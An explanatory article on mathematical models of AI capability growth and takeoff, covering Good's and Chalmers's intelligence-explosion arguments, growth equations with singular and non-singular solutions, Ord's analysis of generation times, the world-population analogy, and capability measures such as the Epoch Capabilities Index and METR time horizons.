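# Mathematical models of AI capability growth and takeoff

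## What a model of AI progress tries to explain

Mathematical models of AI progress are equations that relate how fast AI systems improve to the inputs that improve them: computing power, data, research staff and, increasingly, the work of AI systems themselves. Much of the mathematics comes from economics, where it describes how inventions build up over time. Researchers apply it to the narrower question of whether AI progress would fade, continue at its old pace, or speed up on its own if AI could do some or all of the research that produces better AI. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from partly automating research to far exceeding humans at it. Writers on the subject disagree about how fast takeoff would be and whether it would happen at all.

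### The inputs, and four pieces of arithmetic

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the current estimates of how fast each input grows, though these are patchy. Computing power, or compute, is used in three ways. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Experimental compute goes to research runs that never become a released model; by one estimate, it made up about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Inference compute runs trained models, including those used for research. There are no public data on how much of their research budgets AI companies spend on inference.

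Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so if the same result needs a third of the compute, A has tripled. A common estimate is that A triples each year for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large amount of text. Estimates for the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Hardly any figures exist for spending on data, the remaining input.

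Efficiency, written A, is a stock, a quantity that accumulates. The improvement that research adds per month or year is a flow, written dA/dt. If A is 100 and research adds 5 a month, the growth rate (flow divided by stock) is 5 per cent a month. At that rate, A doubles in about 14 months. The flow is then 10 a month, but the growth rate is still 5 per cent. Monthly gains can therefore keep getting larger while growth remains steadily exponential. In these models, progress accelerates only when the growth rate itself rises. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. This is an average efficiency gain of a little over 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling about every nine months.

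An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1 per cent more researchers find 0.5 per cent more improvements a month, the elasticity is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5, doubling the researchers multiplies the number of improvements found each month by about 1.41. The elasticity of Y to X is ∂log Y/∂log X, and for a power function Y = X^a it equals a everywhere. Elasticities multiply along a chain, so if efficiency raises capability with an elasticity of 2, and capability raises the flow of discoveries with an elasticity of 0.2, then efficiency raises the flow of discoveries through capability with an elasticity of 0.4.

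### Good's argument

The idea that these models try to make exact is older than most of the data. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set it out in a few sentences. Irving John Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. His argument breaks into four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
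2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps follow almost from the definition, and the main problem is in the fourth. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) supplies some of the missing reasoning. Humans designed the first such machine, so a machine that can outdo any human design can design a machine better than itself. This argument does not establish how much better the successor would be, and a long run of successors that are each barely better than the last would not be an explosion.

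### Chalmers's version, and the premise it exposes

Chalmers, a philosopher, divided the argument into three named premises so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI within centuries. The extension premise is that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and the amplification premise is that AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, lack of will or deliberate prevention.

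For equivalence he offers two arguments: the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and blind evolution has already produced human-level intelligence once. The case for extension rests on the method. Almost every computer program can be improved, so if people reach AI by programming or machine learning they can probably push the same method further. (Emulating a brain more and more faithfully would not, by itself, produce anything cleverer than the brain.)

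Amplification restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount δ. If every system can create a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, enough repetitions produce AI++. The induction works only if increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Good's argument also depends on this thesis, though he never states it.

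Chalmers also gives a formal version. Let G be a system's ability and G′ the highest ability of any system it could create. Then for any two systems a and b, with a the abler, the thesis requires

G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

In other words, the elasticity of the successor's ability to the designer's ability must be at least 1. If each generation is 10 per cent abler than the last, 49 generations multiply ability more than a hundredfold. But Chalmers also describes a case in which a gain of 10 per cent yields only 5 per cent at the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, which corresponds to an elasticity of about one half. Ability then keeps rising forever, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made the same objection in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), arguing that an AI might improve itself an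 infinite number of times and still change by a bounded amount overall.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle, but he leans towards proportionality anyway. His main evidence is that small differences between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Turing designed a computer, for example, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is weak evidence for a numerical threshold because it compares two people at one moment in history, while the thesis concerns what happens at the fortieth generation, after the easier discoveries have been made. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, judges the growth assumptions behind such arguments scientifically implausible and finds Chalmers's defence of them inadequate.

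The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. A series that grows by 10 per cent a step on the original scale rises by a fixed amount each step on the logarithmic scale, so its percentage gains there shrink. The induction also sets no timescale, because its steps are generations, and a generation could take a week or thirty years. Chalmers gets "soon after" only by further assuming that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

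His argument avoids the objection that "intelligence" may not be a single thing. It needs only some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that increases with the first. Whether skill at programming also brings skill at science or diplomacy is a separate factual question.

### The first attempts at equations

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recast the proportionality thesis as a question about returns on investment. He asked how much additional cognitive work an AI, or a population of AIs, gains by putting cognitive work into better algorithms or faster computers. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The chain reaction in the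 reactor depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced through fission. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

Yudkowsky sketches three cases for AI. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". For example, if returns grow as the logarithm of the work invested, 1,000 units of work return 6.908 units (in natural logarithms). Reinvesting those raises the total return to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion": AI gradually takes over more of the economy's cognitive labour, and growth speeds up over a period long enough to give people some chance to react. If k is far above 1, the result is an explosion. In support of this last case, he notes that human evolution did not need exponentially more selection to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, and that no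 human inventor has been able to reinvest the proceeds in a larger or faster brain.

The speed of a feedback loop depends on both k, the return per turn, and the generation time, which is how long each turn takes. The reactor's k was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent, and he acknowledges that nobody had the knowledge of cognitive algorithms that Fermi had of neutrons. He left the value of k for AI as an open problem.

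A year later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, proposed a compact formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. The formula includes time and separates the effort applied from the difficulty of the problem. Suppose that the system does all the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles each time intelligence doubles, intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance halves each time, the growth rate doubles with every doubling of intelligence, and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. The outcome therefore depends on how recalcitrance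 changes as the system improves, which the formula does not specify. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, identifies this weakness, pointing out that his case for an explosion draws on the premise that recalcitrance is likely to be lower for machines than for humans because of the physical properties of computers.

Neither proposal specifies a unit of intelligence, a measured value of k or recalcitrance, or a generation time. Both also use a single term to cover very different sources of progress. More intelligence could come from better algorithms, which a clever enough system might find in a day, or from more chips, which require building a factory.

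### Four notions that get run together

Cunningham and colleagues complain that people use "recursive self-improvement" for several different things, and they define each one separately. I have slightly reworded their definitions below.

| Notion | Meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system produces today becomes an input to it tomorrow | How strong the loop is |
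| Full automation of AI research | AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers | Whether improvements get harder to find |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | The growth rate rises as the technology improves, with human labour and physical compute fixed | How long the rise lasts |
| Singular growth | Capability goes to infinity in finite time | Where the equation stops describing real machines |

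Nearly every technology has a feedback loop of some kind, so finding one in AI establishes little. What counts is its strength, and here elasticities earn their keep. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, efficiency affects the flow of new improvements by two routes. Directly, past discoveries make later ones easier or harder. Indirectly, efficiency raises capability, and more capable AI does more research. Acceleration sustains itself when the total exceeds 1:

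(elasticity of dA/dt to A) + (elasticity of dA/dt to capability) × (elasticity of capability to A) > 1.

In an example with invented numbers, the direct elasticity is 0.3 and the indirect elasticity, from the chain described earlier, is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The total is 0.7. The feedback loop helps, but each doubling of efficiency still cuts the growth rate by about 19 per cent. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, the 0.2 becomes 0.4 and the total rises to 1.1. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by about 7 per cent, even with no additional researchers or chips.

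Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this condition. A laboratory could hand all its research to AI and still have a total of only 0.7, if good ideas run out quickly or experiments need compute that it does not have. Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong, because he infers an explosion directly from machines that can do the design work. The total can also exceed 1 while humans still do part of the work. Nor does the ability to automate research mean that anyone has done so, because slow adoption or regulation could keep people in their jobs. Even a dramatic acceleration does not count as self-sustaining if it comes from buying more chips every year.

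Self-sustaining acceleration leads to singular growth only if the total stays above 1 by some margin forever. It may well not, because technologies can approach their limits. If a piece of software already runs at 50 per cent of its possible efficiency, AI research can at most double it. Cunningham and colleagues expect some accelerations to be temporary "growth spurts" for this kind of reason. In the classic singular case, which Chalmers retells, AI designers take two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Infinitely many doublings are physically impossible, but even the first few would be startling.

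The vocabulary is confusing because writers define "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean singular growth. Chalmers uses it for Good's recursive mechanism, whether or not anything goes to infinity. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration sustained by better software alone, with the amount of hardware held constant. Someone can therefore expect a software intelligence explosion and reject singular growth without contradiction.

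For decades, the link from AI capability to AI research was too weak to measure, and the dispute remained philosophical. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing rough figures on how much their models contribute to their research, which Cunningham and colleagues could compare with the threshold of 1.

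## Shapes of growth, from fading to infinite in finite time

If the total elasticity of dA/dt to A stays the same however far efficiency rises, one equation describes the whole feedback loop:

dA/dt = kA^p.

Here k is a constant that sets the speed of growth, and p, the growth exponent, is the total elasticity. Small differences in p lead to very different growth paths. In models of research, p depends on how much parallel effort speeds up progress and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its value also depends on the scale chosen for A.

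### Solving the equation

Dividing both sides by A^p and integrating gives the solution. Write A₀ for efficiency today and g for today's growth rate, which equals kA₀^(p−1). For any p except 1,

A(t) = A₀ × [1 − (p − 1)gt]^(−1/(p−1)).

For p = 1 the solution is the ordinary exponential, A(t) = A₀e^(gt).

When p is below 1, the bracket rises in a straight line with time, and A is a power of it. An exponent of 0 gives linear growth, and 0.5 gives quadratic growth. Efficiency still rises without limit, but its growth rate fades towards zero. When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks until it hits zero, and at that moment A is infinite. Setting the bracket to zero gives the date of the blow-up:

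t* = 1/((p − 1)g).

A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite time t*. Its growth rate at time t is g/(1 − t/t*), where g is the starting rate, so the rate has doubled halfway to t* and is ten times g nine tenths of the way there.

Suppose that efficiency triples each year, which is the common estimate for pretraining. Then g is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10 per year, and the formulas give these multiples of today's efficiency:

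| Growth exponent p | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 5.4 | never |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 10 | never |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 23 | never |
| 1 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 81 | never |
| 1.05 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 143 | after about 18 years |
| 1.2 | 3.5 | 18 | 38,000 | after about 4.6 years |

After one year, growth with an exponent of 1.05 is hard to distinguish from plain exponential growth, because the two differ by 3 per cent and estimates of today's efficiency growth differ by far more. By the fourth year, the rows differ greatly.

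The date depends on p − 1, so errors in p matter most when p is close to 1. Moving p from 1.05 to 1.2 divides the waiting time by four. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that if someone knows p is above 1 but cannot rule out values arbitrarily close to 1, the expected waiting time is infinite, even though a blow-up is certain.

They also replace smooth progress with discoveries that arrive at random times, each multiplying A by a fixed factor. The threshold stays at p = 1, but the date of the blow-up becomes random. In their illustration, p is 1.39 and efficiency initially doubles about every four and a half months. If each discovery raises efficiency by 1 per cent, the blow-up has a 90 per cent chance of coming between 15.5 and 17.9 months from the start. If each discovery doubles efficiency, that range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months.

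In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. He started from Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every two years or so, which follows if human researchers add knowledge at a constant pace. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed V, so dV/dt = V², which is the growth equation with p = 2. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 2003) solved the case p = (n + 1)/n with A and g both starting at 1, and found a singularity at t = n, which matches the formula for t*. Moravec wrote that he had been surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity.

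### Faster than every exponential, yet never infinite

When feedback takes the form A^p with a fixed exponent p, any growth that is faster than every exponential also reaches infinity in finite time. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) showed that this does not hold for feedback in general. Ord writes the exponent as r, a letter other writers use for a different quantity.

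He starts from the general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. Climbing by a small amount dA takes a time dA/f(A). The whole climb from A₀ to infinity therefore takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If this integral is finite, growth is singular. If it is infinite, A is finite at every date, however fast it rises.

The standard example of the second kind is dA/dt = A log A. The relative growth rate is log A, which has no upper limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A stays finite at every finite time, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which goes to infinity, though extremely slowly. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t. Starting from 10, A passes 500 after one unit of time and 24 million after two, and after three it has 21 digits. If the logarithm is squared, so that f(A) = A(log A)², the integral of 1/f(A)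 is finite and A becomes infinite in finite time.

Such growth could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that it lies in a narrow gap between exponential and singular growth, and that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth out of it. The gap is much wider if the feedback loop takes time to complete.

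### Why a blow-up needs ever shorter turns

A differential equation lets every improvement speed up the search for the next one immediately. Real improvements take longer to feed back, since a better model has to finish training before it can help with research. Ord therefore counts in turns of the loop. If A_n is the level after n turns, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n).

If each turn adds f(A) = A² to A, a sequence that starts at 1 continues 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. The solution of the corresponding differential equation reaches infinity in the time of a single turn, but the sequence never does, because only finitely many turns fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same reasoning applies to any f and any minimum generation time, however short.

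Li and colleagues proved a similar result for a continuous model in which new discoveries start to help with research only after a fixed delay. Any delay at all removes the singularity. With a delay of three months and the same illustrative estimates as before, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so growth is still far faster than exponential. Their proof requires the delay to apply to all AI labour, so a model that also had a channel of instant feedback would need separate treatment.

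Generation times might also shrink. Let T_n be the length of the nth turn and ΔA_n the gain from it. Ord's theorem is that A blows up if and only if the sum of all the T_n is finite and the sum of all the ΔA_n is infinite. The first condition means that infinitely many turns fit into a finite period. Turns of ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on satisfy it because they take one year altogether. Turns of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also get shorter without limit, but their sum is infinite. The second condition excludes cases like the one Chalmers described, where ability keeps rising but never passes a fixed level.

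Neither condition can compensate for the other. Ord compares two loops to show how sharp the division is. In the first, the nth turn takes time 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A, which produces no singularity even though A grows at a rate that is hard to write down. In the second, the nth turn takes time 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A, but this produces a singularity.

So the length of each generation matters more than the size of its gain. This is easy to miss in continuous models because they contain only a doubling time, which combines the two. If the generation time is fixed and the gains keep growing, the doubling time falls to zero without any blow-up. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

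### Solomonoff's doublings, with a floor and a ceiling

The classic example of a singularity goes back to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Computer speed doubles after 2 years, then after 1 more year, then after ½, and so on, becoming infinite at year 4. The growth exponent is 2, since the relative growth rate is proportional to the speed. Both of Ord's conditions hold, because the lengths of the turns add up to a finite time and the speed has no limit. The singularity therefore still occurs when growth happens in separate steps instead of smoothly.

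The example fails as a description of real computers. On this schedule the eleventh doubling takes 17 hours and the twenty-first takes a minute, which leaves one minute to design, manufacture and install the new chips. The example also assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research, whereas Moore's law has needed more and more labour and capital. Hal Finney, a computer scientist, made this objection to Moravec's equations in a mailing-list discussion that survives in Robin Hanson's reply, *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999). Finney expected diminishing returns and losses from coordinating so many computers and people to break the link between computing power and the growth of knowledge.

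Suppose that a doubling can never take less than six months. The first three doublings still finish at years 2, 3 and 3½, and another follows every half-year. At year 4, when the original series reaches infinity, computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. The minimum doubling time replaces the singularity with a return to exponential growth, now four times as fast as Moore's law. By year 10 there have been 16 doublings, a 65,536-fold gain, while the old trend would have given a 32-fold gain.

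Ord thinks floors like this are likely. The loops that could improve AI take anywhere from seconds, for rewriting the software around a model, to months, for better pretraining, to decades, for replacing the machines that print chips. The fastest loops cover only a small part of the work and would probably stop producing gains if nothing else changed. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) likewise find that delays are shortest in software, where each turn means training a new model, and longest in chip production, which involves building factories.

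At the floor, growth becomes linear if each turn adds a fixed amount. It becomes exponential if each turn adds a fixed proportion, which Ord finds quite plausible.

A ceiling on capability acts later. The simplest equation for it is

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K),

where K is the ceiling. At a tenth of K the growth rate has lost a tenth of its full value, and at nine tenths of K it has lost nine tenths. Plotted against time, A follows an S-curve that levels off at K. Combining the floor and the ceiling gives Ord's picture of an explosion in four phases. Human research first drives an exponential at the familiar pace. Growth then speeds up as AI takes over and turns get shorter, runs for a while as a much faster exponential, and finally flattens out.

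The ceiling could be lower than the greatest intelligence that physics allows. Ord lists examples, such as the best that any neural network could do with a given amount of compute, or a limit set by a shortage of data for skills that nobody has written down. An explosion could therefore happen and still stop at a level that depends on where it started. If K is less than ten times the present level, the fast exponential phase may hardly appear.

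### World population, the longest test

Human population shows how a hyperbolic model fares in practice. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted one to two thousand years of population estimates with a curve proportional to 1/(t* − t), which is the growth equation with p = 2. In their fit, population becomes infinite at t*, which fell on Friday, 13 November 2026.

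The formula matches the history only loosely. When scaled to match the 3 billion people alive in 1960, it gives about 100 million for AD 1, and most historical estimates are two or three times higher. But unlike any exponential, it captures the main fact that the growth rate itself had been rising for centuries.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that a population's growth rate should rise in step with its size, because more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people. Ord summarises Kremer's finding that this was roughly true over the past million years. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. The larger regions, which could hold more people, had more advanced technology by 1500. This comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than a curve fitted to population totals, because many processes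 can produce a rising curve.

The trend broke soon after 1960. The formula's growth rate is 1/(t* − t), which is 1.5 per cent a year for 1960 and about 15 per cent for 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. Starting from 3 billion people in 1960, the formula gives 7.5 billion for 2000 and 29 billion for 2020, but the actual populations were about 6.1 and 7.8 billion. The world now has a little over 8 billion people, a month before the date at which the formula predicts an infinite population.

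The break happened because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer and better educated, not because of famine. Better technology no longer led to proportionately more people, though the other links in the loop continued to work. The fitted curve showed no sign beforehand that this link would weaken.

In 2020, David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a random version of the equation to world economic output since 10,000 BC. The median simulated path still reached infinity in the 2040s. In a random model, the slower growth of the past half-century can be a run of bad luck within an accelerating trend. Allowing for luck makes the model more realistic than von Foerster's curve, but it also makes the trend harder to refute. The fall in birth rates, however, was a lasting change in how families respond to wealth rather than bad luck.

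The population record therefore supports hyperbolic growth over a long period but counts against extrapolating it. It does not show that AI growth must break in a similar way. A company that wants more AI workers can run more copies or make each copy cheaper to run, so the link that weakened for humans could hold for AI. Other links, such as the supply of experiments or chips, could weaken instead.

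### What a finite stretch of growth can show

Someone who studied population in 1960 could have measured an exponent near 2 and been right about the past. Ord warns of a similar problem in measuring AI progress. Whether growth is singular depends on f(A) over the whole range of A up to infinity, but a measurement covers only a small part of that range. Returns could be high now and fall later, or be low now and rise. Without strong assumptions about the shape of f, a measured elasticity above 1 therefore does not prove that there will be a singularity, nor does one below 1 rule it out. Ord still considers such measurements limited evidence, and would also look at how the elasticity has been changing and how far the generation time can fall.

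A quantity's growth rate can keep rising without the quantity becoming infinite in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives an example in which a measure of intelligence, A, grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If that pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would rise more than a thousandfold in a year but remain finite at all times.

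Most practical questions concern a gain of that size, and for these it matters much less whether growth ends in a singularity. In the illustration in Li and colleagues, the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months on average, and each later one takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Nine doublings, a 512-fold gain, take 17.3 months, and the infinitely many remaining doublings fit into the next 1.7 months. Without acceleration, nine doublings would take 40.5 months.

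If no doubling can take less than one month, the singularity disappears, but nine doublings still take only 18.2 months, less than a month longer than without the limit. A two-month minimum raises the total to about 22.6 months, still little more than half the time at constant speed. Only a minimum close to the present doubling time would remove most of the acceleration.

Ord's own pair of loops makes the same point in an extreme form, because the loop that never reaches a singularity would be far more dangerous to live through. Both loops start with A = 1, and each has finished four turns after 2.1 units of time. By then, A has 620 digits in the loop that never reaches a singularity. In the other loop, A is about 3, and the singularity is roughly 100 units of time away.

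The classification still matters for claims about unlimited progress, and the work on generation times matters for any claim because it identifies what would slow the process down. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that self-improvement probably would not cause an intelligence explosion, but he does not take this to mean that progress would be slow. If AI made all research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring ten years of progress at the human pace.

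## General capability as a number

Every growth model needs a quantity that grows. Algorithmic efficiency works because researchers can measure it in compute, which has a natural unit. But the feedback loop also includes capability, meaning what an AI system can do, which has no obvious unit.

Measuring general capability involves two problems. The first is ranking systems, such as deciding which of two is more capable when one is better at coding and the other at mathematics. The second is assigning numbers to the ranks. Even if everyone agreed on the order of all AI systems, the order would not show how far apart they are. Ord thinks far fewer people recognise this second problem, although the choice of numbers determines whether progress looks linear or exponential.

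### One record, several curves

Chess ratings show the difficulty clearly. In the Bradley-Terry model, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, stretched so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose that a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 200 Elo points a year. Ignoring draws, its record looks like this:

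| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 3 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 4 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The Elo lead rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of games won levels off. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, the growth exponent p is 0 for Elo and 1 for strength. Ord points out that papers that describe chess AI as improving "only linearly" could equally well describe the improvement as exponential. Playing more games could not settle which description is right, because all these measures describe the same games.

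### Building the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and most benchmarks can measure progress only over a narrow range of ability. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

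They assume that each model has one capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is a logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The curve is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard.

Researchers can use the formula to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose benchmarks P and Q both have a slope of 1, and model X scores 73 per cent on P and 27 per cent on Q. X's capability is then 1 unit above P's difficulty and 1 unit below Q's, so Q is 2 units harder than P. If model Y scores 50 per cent on P and model Z scores 50 per cent on Q, then Z is 2 units more capable than Y, although they share no benchmark.

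With real data, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.
2. Find the values of C, D and α that together bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values.
3. Fix the zero and the unit. Adding 5 to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1.
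4. Stretch the scale to convenient numbers. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In September 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, at 167 on its index. Scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. Astra is 17 points above GPT-5, a slightly smaller gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The current index adds Bayesian modelling to give each estimate an uncertainty range, and Epoch AI may revisit the two calibration points as new models and benchmarks come in.

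According to Epoch AI, the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This equal spacing comes from how the formula is written. If S = e^C and T = e^D, the odds for a score are (S/T)^α, and the formula fits the data exactly as well as before. S is then the same kind of strength as in chess. Ho and colleagues find that C rose by about 0.55 units a year among leading models, which means that S grew by 73 per cent a year. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent also fits the scores about as well as the S-curve.

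When Ho and colleagues added older data, they estimated the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1 unit, though many users felt that the earlier step was larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the later step feel smaller. They also warn that their estimates for early models rest on sparse data. Both explanations are plausible, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would show the users were wrong about the distances.

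### Building a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, ties capability to a measure outside the test results: the time a skilled person needs for the same task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a skilled person a few seconds, and the longest take about 30 hours.

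Professionals with about five years of experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times, and researchers estimated it themselves for 21 tasks. Each AI agent, meaning a model plus the software that lets it use tools, then tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues counted each run as a success or a failure against a threshold based on human performance. Finally, they fitted a curve for each agent:

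success rate = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here h is the time horizon, the task length t at which the success rate is 50 per cent, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Ho and colleagues have to infer difficulty from the scores, whereas METR measures it by timing people on the tasks.

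o3's horizon was about 110 minutes. Horizons for 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter, which would be roughly 22 minutes for o3. If the same curve held at higher success rates, o3 would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about half a minute, though Kwa and colleagues say they have too little data to measure success rates that high. The calculation does not include the agent's own working time, so a horizon is not how long an agent can work unattended, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out.

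The result also depends on which people METR times. On a small set of real changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI agents' success rates matched those expected from the contractors' times. A ten-hour horizon based on newcomers' times could therefore be half an hour to two hours for people who know the code. If the ratio is constant, the choice of whom to time shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing the growth rate.

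METR has since expanded the set to 228 tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks.

The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale, C, explains 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and that each extra unit of C multiplies the horizon by about 40. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. A steady rise in the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in METR's time horizon, much as a steady rise in Elo rating corresponds to exponential growth in the odds of winning.

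### What the minutes measure

A time horizon has an interpretable unit, but equal multiples of it may not be equal steps in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data on 26 AI systems. It estimates how hard each task is for AI from which systems solve it, then fits a flexible curve relating this difficulty to how long the task takes humans. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

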